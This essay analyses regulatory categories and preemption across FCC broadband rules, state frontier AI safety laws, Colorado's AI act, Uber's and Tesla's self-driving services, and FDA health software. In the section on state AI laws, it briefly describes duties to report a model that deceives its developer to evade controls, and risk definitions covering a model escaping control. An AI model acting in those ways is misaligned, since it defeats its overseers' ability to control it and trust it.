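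The majority replied that Charter's customers needed new equipment and that the ability to call traditional phones was a vital selling point. But people have always bought phone service to call other people's phones. Grasz has the better argument, because Congress defined a telecommunications service "regardless of the facilities used". Charter did offer extra features, such as turning voicemail into text, but the majority didn't base its decision on them.

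### An agency needs power from Congress

The main limit on preemption by agencies comes from *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), a dispute over accounting. Phone companies recover the cost of equipment from customers over its expected life. A $1,000 switch would cost customers $100 a year over ten years, or $50 a year over twenty. The FCC favoured faster recovery and tried to make states use its methods when they set prices for in-state calls.

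The Supreme Court ruled for the states because Congress had reserved in-state phone service to them. The FCC believed its methods would help competition, but the justices held that an agency cannot preempt state law "unless and until Congress confers power upon it". Without that power, a federal agency can't displace a state law even if its own policy is better.

The Court made an exception for services whose interstate and in-state parts can't be separated. The Vonage order fits that exception fairly well, because Congress gave the FCC power over interstate calls. The *Charter* decision is harder to defend on that ground, because Charter's service was tied to a fixed location and the FCC had never classified it.

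### Net neutrality as a test

Net neutrality is the principle that a broadband provider should treat internet traffic equally. Under a net neutrality rule, a cable company that owns a film service can't slow down a rival's films or charge the rival for a faster route to customers. The FCC's power to impose such rules came to depend largely on broadband's legal category, which changed repeatedly.

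| Date | Decision | Broadband's category | Consequence for state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FCC order | Telecommunications service | FCC planned to preempt inconsistent state rules |
| 2018 | FCC order | Information service | FCC tried to bar state net neutrality rules |
| 2019 | *Mozilla v. FCC* | Information service | FCC had no power to impose that bar |
| 2022 | *ACA Connects v. Bonta* | Information service | California could enforce its net neutrality law while the case continued |
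| April 2024 | FCC order | Telecommunications service | None, because a court suspended the order |
| April 2024 | *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* | Information service, under the 2018 order | New York could cap prices for low-income households |
| January 2025 | Sixth Circuit ruling | Information service | Court did not rule on state laws |

Customers bought much the same service throughout. In 2018 the FCC justified the lighter category partly by pointing out that broadband providers look up websites' numerical addresses and store copies of content closer to users. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted this in *Mozilla* as a reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute (edited opinion in Benjamin and Speta, *Internet and Telecommunication Regulation*, 2020).

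The FCC's 2018 order also tried to bar states from imposing any requirement that the agency had "repealed or decided to refrain from imposing", or any stricter one. The D.C. Circuit struck down this part of the order because the FCC had no lawful source of authority for it, a failure the court called "fatal" in a passage quoted by EFF, a digital rights group. By calling broadband an information service, the FCC had put it outside Title II, the part of the act that gives the agency most of its power over phone companies. The court found no other source of authority either, according to a law firm's summary, *Federal Appeals Court Upholds Internet Reclassification*. The FCC hadn't claimed "ancillary" authority, which lets it regulate something nearby when that helps it carry out a duty from Congress.

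After *Mozilla*, providers could still challenge particular state laws for conflicting with federal law. They challenged California's 2018 statute, which bans blocking, slowing and paid prioritization of internet traffic. They argued that the statute conflicted with the FCC's 2018 policy and the Communications Act, and that federal law occupied the whole field of interstate services.

In *ACA Connects*, the Ninth Circuit rejected all three arguments. Because the FCC had given up its own power to regulate broadband in this way, it could not use its policy to preempt the states. The act forbids the FCC to treat information services like phone companies, but that limit does not apply to California. The court also found that federal law does not bar states from regulating services that cross their borders.

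New York went further and regulated prices. Its Affordable Broadband Act requires providers to offer low-income households a basic connection for $15 a month or a faster one for $20. A trial judge blocked the law in 2021, but the Second Circuit (2024) reversed that decision over one dissent. The FCC had given up its authority over broadband prices in its 2018 order, so it could not stop New York from regulating them.

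### Two views of federal inaction

The Eighth Circuit treated the federal decision not to regulate an information service as a policy that states must respect. In *Mozilla*, the D.C. Circuit required the FCC to show that Congress had given it power over the subject.

In 2004 the FCC was protecting its authority over Vonage's interstate calls, and Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* describes the agency's preemption of state rules on internet telephony as a use of ancillary authority. In 2018 the FCC disclaimed the power to regulate broadband but still tried to preempt state rules. A court could therefore uphold the Vonage order and strike down the 2018 preemption without contradicting itself. It would struggle to accept the reasoning of both *Charter* and *Mozilla*, because in *Charter* state regulation supposedly conflicted with federal nonregulation itself.

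The Supreme Court declined to review *Charter* in 2019. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, agreed with denying review but doubted that a policy of nonregulation is "law" under the Supremacy Clause. In *Hencely*, the Court insisted on a constitutional text or a federal statute, which makes the *Charter* reasoning look even weaker.

Broadband providers have a serious practical argument on the other side, because a provider that can't easily run its network differently in each state has to follow the strictest state's rules. Judge Williams, dissenting from this part of *Mozilla*, objected that the FCC could lawfully free broadband from Title II but could not give the decision any effect. In a passage quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he complained that "the most draconian state policy trumps all else". The Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament over Broadband Internet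 Access Services* also treats *Mozilla* as a blow to the FCC's long-standing practice of preempting states by not regulating.

A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, responds to *Mozilla* by arguing that the FCC's choice of the lighter category should displace conflicting state laws, because Congress let the FCC interpret the two categories and the FCC made its choice after a formal rulemaking. But an agency may have the authority to decide that a service falls outside its main rules without having the authority to decide that nobody else may regulate it. Williams identified a real problem with that distinction, but Congress can fix it by adding a sentence to a statute.

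The Sixth Circuit changed the legal basis for the lighter category in January 2025. After *Loper Bright*, the court no longer had to defer to the FCC's reading of the act, and it concluded for itself that broadband is an information service. It therefore set aside the FCC's 2024 order, which would have restored federal net neutrality rules. Providers still had only lighter federal duties, such as disclosing how they manage their networks.

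Providers can now argue that Congress itself chose light regulation, which sounds more like "law" than an FCC policy does. But the Ninth Circuit's answer still applies, because Congress stopped the FCC from treating broadband providers like phone companies and did not apply that restriction to the states.

### Why the lighter category exposed providers to the states

Under Title II, the FCC can choose not to apply particular duties to a service, which is called forbearance. The act bars state commissions from enforcing provisions that the FCC has set aside. The Second Circuit reasoned that if the FCC had kept broadband in Title II and declined to regulate prices, that decision would have preempted state price rules. The 2015 order did roughly this, combining net neutrality rules with forbearance from price regulation.

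A provider that mainly feared price caps might therefore have been safer in the heavier category. In an invented example, Title II duties cost a provider $10 million a year, and the FCC protects it from state price rules. Moving to the lighter category saves the $10 million, but if New York and two other states then impose price caps that each cost the provider $4 million a year, it ends up $2 million a year worse off. The providers' choice was still defensible, because several years passed before any court upheld a state price cap, and a future FCC could have withdrawn its forbearance and regulated prices itself.

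AI developers could repeat the mistake if they asked Congress for a lightly regulated federal category and assumed that it would displace state law. If the statute gave no agency power over AI models and did not mention state law, developers would be placed much like broadband providers after 2018. Public Knowledge relies on the same principle to argue that the FCC can't preempt state AI laws. Congress could avoid the problem by expressly preempting those laws or imposing a moratorium on them.

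### AT&T leaves the New York home broadband market

The Supreme Court refused to hear the providers' appeal in December 2024, and New York's price law took effect on 15 January 2025. That day, AT&T stopped offering customers in the state Internet Air, its home broadband service delivered over the mobile network. The company blamed the price limits.

AT&T could not have avoided the law by moving its head office, just as pork producers could not avoid California's. It could accept the lost revenue or leave the state. If its normal price were $55 a month, each household that chose the $15 plan would bring in $480 less a year.

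AT&T gave up unusually little by leaving, because it had no wired home broadband business in New York and continued to sell mobile phone service there. A cable company that has spent decades laying wires under Buffalo can't move them to another state. AT&T's exit is therefore weak evidence about whether the main providers would leave, though it deprived New Yorkers of a competitor to those providers.

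AT&T had reacted differently to California's net neutrality law in 2021. It ended, nationwide, an arrangement that let companies pay to keep their content from counting towards customers' data limits, explaining that the internet does not recognise state borders. A provider can easily charge a different price in New York, or sell nothing there, but running separate network rules for California is harder.

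## What state AI safety laws require and which firms they reach

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for companies that train the most powerful AI models. As of early December 2026, only California's is in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois phases in its duties between then and January 2028. AT&T could leave New York's home broadband market at little cost, but an AI developer would find these laws much harder to avoid.

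California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a heavily amended version in March 2026. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it is the first of the three laws to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

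All three laws address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The laws don't cover a chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice.

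The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
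| Frontier developer | Trains a general-purpose model with over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $500 million in revenue last year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Activity in the state | None specified | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Specified only for registration |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
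| Report with each new model | All; more detail from large developers | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, for large developers |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration | No | Every two years, with a share of the state's costs | Every year, with a share of the state's costs |
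| Maximum main penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a financial services office for registration | Attorney General; the emergency management agency for registration |

### What the duties involve

A large developer writes its own safety framework, which must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. None of the three laws sets a level of risk at which the developer must stop. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own framework, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

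A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, a developer that had promised to have outside biologists test every new model could change this to testing "where appropriate". Critics and customers would at least see the change.

Developers must publish a report on a new model no later than they release the model. Smaller developers have to give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, so they can't avoid oversight altogether by keeping a powerful model in-house.

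In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a developer has met its duties under the framework section of the act, including the duty to follow its own framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who will presumably want to be hired again. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and security details, even from the copy it sends to the state.

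Under all three laws, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that finds a copy of its weights on a criminal's server would therefore usually not have to report the theft until someone is hurt, though a warning would be most useful before then. But even if nobody has been hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

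If engineers find such a model at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 and nobody is in immediate danger, their company must notify New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday and California by 16 March. The company will probably write one report by Thursday and send it to all three states, so California's longer deadline will matter much less after this year.

California and Illinois specifically protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In California, if an employee shows that a report contributed to their firing, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway. New York's final act has no whistleblower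 protections, as Davis Polk points out, so its officials will depend more on what companies choose to tell them.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. In the earlier formula, even a 50% chance of a $1 million penalty adds only $500,000 to the cost of disobeying. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits probably give large developers a stronger reason to comply.

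### Why moving doesn't help

SB 53's definitions don't mention where a developer is based or where it trains its models. A developer that moved its head office from San Francisco to Austin and trained its next model in Texas would therefore have the same status under the law, as long as the model still took more than 10^26 operations to train and the company's revenue was unchanged. California's courts could enforce the law only if the company had some connection to the state, which selling access to Californians should easily provide.

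New York's act applies if a model is even partly "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Offering the model to New Yorkers is enough, and having a few engineers use an unreleased version in a Manhattan office might be too. A developer based elsewhere is in much the same position as an out-of-state farmer who must follow California's rules on housing pigs to sell pork there.

### What a developer can still do

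A developer trying to stay below the computing threshold of 10^26 operations has to count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves a model by rewarding good outputs. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train at first and 2 × 10^25 to improve has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

Distillation is a better way to stay under the computing threshold, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs and get similar abilities with much less computing. New York's original act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing (Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*), but the final version dropped that clause. A company could escape all three laws by distilling a competitor's model, but if it distils its own frontier model, it still has duties for the large one.

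California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt any changes.

A company can't avoid the $500 million revenue test by putting a model in a subsidiary with no revenue, because the test counts every company under common control. The computing test has no such rule. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and its sister company adds another 8 × 10^25, the finished model is over the threshold, but each company could argue that it used too little computing to be a frontier developer.

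The argument is weak in New York and Illinois because their laws define a "person" to include a group "acting in concert". California's SB 53 does not define the word, but it directs courts to read the act liberally, and the argument would probably fail there too. Relying on it also becomes impractical for bigger models, since a model that took 10^27 operations to train would need at least ten such companies.

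A minority investment is a more realistic route. Suppose a large technology company wants to invest in a start-up that has $300 million in revenue and has trained a frontier model. The start-up becomes a large frontier developer if the investor buys control, but not if it buys a 30% stake without control. In the second case, the start-up needs no safety framework or Illinois audit. It must still report incidents, but none of the three laws applies its main civil penalty to smaller developers, even for failing to report.

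A developer could avoid New York's law by withholding a model from the state, if it also kept its staff there from working on or using the model. This is less certain to work in California or Illinois, whose framework duties don't depend on where the model is available. A developer that sells any frontier model in those states would struggle to claim that it has no connection with them.

A developer also gains little by withholding a model from one state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as using "the same core regulatory template", so a developer that leaves New York still has to write a framework for California. It would avoid New York's registration costs and one more incident report, but lose its customers there. Illinois's audit requirement may even have a "California effect", raising standards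 outside the state, because developers must publish the results.

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. For example, a military customer might forbid a company to disclose anything about a model's failures, and the company could then argue that the contract bars it from reporting an incident to California. The word "strictly" should keep this exception narrow, but the company helps write the contract, so it has some influence over which state duties still apply. New York's and Illinois's acts have no equivalent clause.

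### The federal reporting track

SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of California's rules, if California's Office of Emergency Services has designated one. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to address catastrophic risk and has reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. Once a developer declares that it will follow the designated standard, meeting that standard counts as meeting California's.

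A large developer that declares it will follow a federal document instead of the state rules violates SB 53 if it misses the federal deadline, even if the document is only guidance and carries no penalty of its own. California's attorney general can therefore enforce voluntary federal guidance against that developer. The developer can later withdraw its declaration and return to the state rules.

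This choice is much safer than the one Kalshi claimed. California decides which federal standards qualify, and it must withdraw a designation if the standard becomes too weak. The developer mainly saves paperwork. But the state may lose information, because the federal standard doesn't have to require a report to California. If a developer reported a deceptive model only to the federal government, California's emergency officials might not find out.

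New York avoids this problem by requiring developers on its federal track to send the state a copy of each report at the same time. Illinois lets a federal standard replace its whole act, including the framework, but only if the standard also requires comparable independent audits. A federal rule limited to incident reports could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

### Colorado's law on the use of AI

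Colorado regulates AI according to how companies use it, whatever the size of the model. Its 2024 act covered "high-risk" systems, which made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law presumed that developers had taken such care if they followed specified steps. Developers had to give deployers information about the system and the documents needed to assess its impact, and to publish a summary of their high-risk systems (Tech Policy Press' *Colorado Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*). Deployers also had to take steps against discrimination, including impact assessments.

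Colorado's original AI act never took effect. The state delayed it from February to June 2026, and in April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement during a lawsuit (Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's new AI law still focuses on important decisions and requires developers to give deployers information. It drops the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)) and its impact assessments (Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026)). It replaces them with requirements for transparency, documentation and consumer rights when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced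 by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

Suppose an employer in Denver buys software that scores job applicants, and the software gives older people lower scores. The 2024 act would have required both the seller and the employer to take reasonable steps to prevent this. The new law instead requires the seller to document the software and the employer to tell applicants about it. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the new law voids any contract clause that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination (Holland & Knight (2026)).

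The replacement is broader in one respect, since it has no exemption for small businesses that deploy these tools, as Alston & Bird note. It could cover a small landlord that uses simple scoring software. But the developer of a huge model might have no obligations under it if nobody uses the model for these decisions.

As with the frontier laws, a company gains little by moving out of Colorado, because the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* protects Colorado residents who apply for jobs and anyone whom a company doing business in Colorado evaluates for an opportunity there. A company has more room to argue about whether its software "materially influences" a decision. If a manager interviews only the 20 highest-scoring applicants out of 500, the software clearly influences the result. If the manager reads all 500 applications before seeing the scores, the company can plausibly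 claim that the software doesn't. The software could be the same in both cases, so regulators would have to look at how the manager actually uses the scores.

### Costs and enforcement so far

California is the only one of these states where enforcement could have begun by early December 2026. Its Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027, and individual reports are exempt from public records requests. Until the first summary appears, outsiders can't tell from official publications how many incidents developers have reported, if any. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

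There is also little evidence on cost. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 accepts the system cards that many of them publish with new models. The extra cost for these companies is therefore probably modest, though it would be higher for a developer without these practices in place. Illinois's audits are a new expense, and any estimate of their cost made before 2028 is a forecast.

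Many in the technology industry warned that Colorado's 2024 act would make companies avoid doing business in the state (Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*). That warning may have helped weaken the law, but it remains a prediction because no company ever had to comply with the act, though some may have spent money preparing for it.

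## Categories and locations AI firms already choose between

The frontier laws leave developers little room to choose a category, because coverage depends mostly on computing power and revenue. Companies have more choice under laws that depend on what an AI system does or what its maker says it is for. Makers of self-driving cars, health software and chatbots have disputed such categories, and Uber moved its self-driving cars to a state with lighter rules.

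### Uber's test cars

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving cars with an employee behind the wheel. California's Department of Motor Vehicles required a permit for testing autonomous vehicles on public roads, and Uber refused to apply for one. State law defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Uber's head of self-driving cars argued that the company's cars didn't meet this definition, because a trained operator had to watch them at all times. He compared them to Teslas running Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that needed no permit, and denied that Uber was exploiting a loophole.

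The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *Uber must follow California's laws*, called this reading "textually plausible but contextually untenable". A company tests a self-driving car to find out whether it can drive without supervision. If a car counted as autonomous only once it could do so, the testing rules would cover no test cars. Smith also distinguished Uber from Tesla, whose customers were mainly trying to get somewhere. Uber's cars were on the road to develop the technology, and Uber called them self-driving.

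Uber probably refused to get a permit more because of the conditions than the price or the wait. Companies with a permit had to report crashes and disclose each year how often their systems disengaged, and they could not charge passengers. A permit was $150, according to Fortune's *Uber Gets Permit to Bring Self-Driving Cars Back to California* (2017), and the DMV said it could issue one in under 72 hours, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016).

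On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, which it considered invalid because they didn't mark the cars as test vehicles (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). The next day Uber loaded the cars onto trucks bound for Arizona, which required no special permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads" (quoted in Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*).

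Moving helped Uber because it was testing cars and didn't yet depend on selling rides in them. A test car can collect useful data in either Tempe or San Francisco.

Uber's label lasted a week in California. In March 2017 the company gave in and accepted a permit for two cars. The other 16 stayed in Arizona, where Uber was already carrying passengers. The move gave Uber 15 months of testing under very light rules, but it lost its San Francisco pilot and some goodwill with regulators in its home state.

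Uber evidently chose Arizona for its rules, but the public record doesn't prove that it didn't believe its own reading of California's definition. It made its case openly and asked the California DMV to explain how its cars differed from Tesla's. But it kept the cars running after the DMV and California's attorney general threatened legal action, and it called them self-driving in public while telling California that they weren't autonomous. Uber seems more likely to have deliberately exploited a drafting error than to have misunderstood the definition.

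### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 45 mph when its system detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.

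About 1.2 seconds before impact, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to make an emergency stop if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. The operator was supposed to step in, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause of the crash, and found that Uber's weak safety culture contributed. Uber had deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, reduced the crew from two operators to one, and rarely checked the camera footage that could show whether operators were paying attention. In 2016 Uber had argued that its cars weren't autonomous because a person watched them constantly, but in Arizona it did too little to make sure that its operators were watching.

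The NTSB listed two other factors: the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight" of testing. Arizona required no application from a company that kept an operator in the car. Investigators learned that the state had collected no safety information from developers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. They also learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, most of them minor.

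None of this shows that the move to Arizona caused the death. The NTSB didn't find that California's rules would have prevented it, and noted that no comprehensive study had examined whether such state rules work. By the time of the death, Uber had held a California permit for a year, with the same safety culture. California required trained operators who actively monitored the car, but not a second operator.

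Pennsylvania addressed the problem more directly in guidance it published after the crash, and partly because of it. To get a state permit to test above 25 mph, a company needs either a second operator in the front of the car or enhanced training for a single operator. A similar review before the Tempe tests might have led an official to ask why Uber had removed its second operator, but under Arizona's rules no official had occasion to ask.

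Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. When Uber returned to public roads that December, it put two operators in each car and monitored their attention in real time. But as of November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Carmakers still face a choice of category, an issue Uber raised when it compared its cars to Teslas. The engineering body SAE International ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, a car can steer and control its speed, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving, at least under some conditions.

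In California, a company that carries passengers faces very different rules depending on which side of that line its cars fall.

| | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road? | A human driver | The system, when it is in control |
| Autonomous vehicle permits from the DMV | None | Separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and full deployment |
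| Test driving required before driverless tests | None | 50,000 autonomous miles for most manufacturers |
| Permission to carry paying passengers | Ordinary charter permit | Charter permit and an autonomous vehicle authorisation |
| Detailed trip data for the state | No | Yes |

The state approved the mileage requirement in April 2026 as part of rules that Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), issues the passenger permits. The CPUC's trip data include passenger numbers, miles driven and any stop in which a car is stuck for more than two minutes, according to Gizmodo.

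Tesla has long told California that its cars are Level 2. In December 2020 it wrote to the DMV that its "Full Self-Driving" software would remain a Level 2 feature even after release to all customers, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). Tesla was charging $10,000 for the software, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, was telling investors that it would turn Teslas into robotaxis. According to a DMV memo quoted by Insurance Journal (2021), Tesla explained that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" and that the company was "still firmly in L2".

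Tesla now runs a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area under the name Robotaxi. It has the same kind of charter permit as a limousine company, according to Electrek. The CPUC said in a statement in ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch* that this permit lets a human drive passengers in a traditional vehicle, not an autonomous one.

Elsewhere, Tesla claims the other category. In a filing with the CPUC, Tesla (2026) described its service in Austin, Texas, as "autonomous". Nevada later authorised the company to run up to 5,000 "fully autonomous vehicles" around Las Vegas in its first year, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

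Tesla can honestly use both labels if it runs the services differently. Its California cars have a driver who is responsible for the trip, so they fit the state's definition of driver assistance better than Uber's test cars did. To that extent, Tesla is complying with the law by changing what it does. Tesla engages in arbitrage by selling rides under a name that suggests a driverless car while following the rules for a car with a chauffeur.

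The Level 2 label lets Tesla avoid permits and the public scrutiny that comes with trip data, but Tesla must pay a driver for every car. At a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour, a car that runs 12 hours a day costs $300 in daily wages. Level 2 trips also don't count towards the 50,000 autonomous miles, so relying on the label can delay a driverless service in California.

Human drivers have advantages too. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped in traffic to wait for remote staff to confirm that they could proceed. Tesla told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that its human drivers completed every ride that day.

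California has had more success challenging Tesla's advertising than its legal category. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced the agency's decision that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV lifted the threat to manufacturing and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its marketing before any suspension of sales. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, and then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reported that Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling.

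The DMV announced Tesla's change of marketing on 17 February 2026, the same day the CPUC received Tesla's objections to two proposals from Waymo. Waymo wanted Level 2 services to get each rider's consent before a trip and to stop calling themselves "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla supported telling customers about the technology in advance, but argued that the driver should decide when to use it. It considered a ban on those names unnecessary because the DMV could already punish misleading advertising. Tesla is fighting the DMV's attempt to do so, which makes this argument less reassuring.

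Tesla has kept its Level 2 label so far. The CPUC (2025) included driver assistance in passenger services when it opened its current rulemaking, but its proposed decision from September, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers matters such as airports and vehicles built without driver controls, and leaves out Level 2 services. Even with the label, a company can't escape federal powers over safety defects by insisting that a human is in charge. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, has investigated Full Self-Driving as a "partial automation system".

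### When health software is a medical device

For health software, the maker's claims help determine the legal category. Federal law treats a product as a medical device, subject to the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. An app that helps people "sleep better" can stay outside the definition, while one that detects sleep apnoea is a device, even if both analyse the same recordings.

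In 2016 Congress excluded software for general wellness and some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. To qualify for the second exclusion, a program must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. It also can't analyse medical images. A program that finds tumours on X-rays is therefore a device, but one that compares a patient's record with treatment guidelines and shows its reasoning may not be. A chatbot that advises patients directly can't use the second exclusion.

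The FDA loosened its guidance on both kinds of software in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance generally treated a program as a device if it gave clinicians a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Developers therefore no longer have to add poor options to avoid enforcement of those rules.

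The revised wellness guidance also covers more wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, provided their makers don't offer the numbers for diagnosing or managing disease. In July 2025 the FDA had warned Whoop, which makes fitness bands, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. The agency reasoned that blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing hypertension. Whoop replied that it offered the feature for wellness, and kept it on the market.

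Six months later, the FDA's policy moved towards Whoop's position. The company had refused to withdraw the feature, which kept its product on sale without FDA review, though it gave up the chance to sell it as a way to manage hypertension. Its reading of the law was at least arguable, because people also track blood pressure as part of general fitness. But the FDA's guidance doesn't change the statute, and a later FDA could withdraw that guidance.

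### When more regulation is the better choice

A health software company that stays outside FDA regulation can still be sued under state law, as can many companies that the FDA regulates. The 1976 medical device statute bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, but whether that protects a company from a patient's claim depends largely on how its product reached the market.

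In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued over a pacemaker that had failed. The Supreme Court let her state-law claims proceed because the FDA had cleared the pacemaker as substantially equivalent to one already on sale, without checking that it was safe.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had approved the catheter through its full process, in which it weighs evidence of safety and effectiveness, and the maker needed permission for any design change that affected safety. The Court held, eight to one, that federal law preempted the patient's claims about the catheter's design and labelling. It noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full approval, compared with 20 hours on a clearance based on similarity to an existing device.

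A company can therefore benefit from heavier federal regulation. Suppose full approval of an AI tool that detects strokes would cost $30 million more than clearance, but would reduce the claims the company expects to pay over the tool's life from $45 million to $10 million. Approval would save $35 million in claims, leaving the company $5 million better off. It would still face some claims, because *Riegel* lets states award damages when a company breaks federal requirements.

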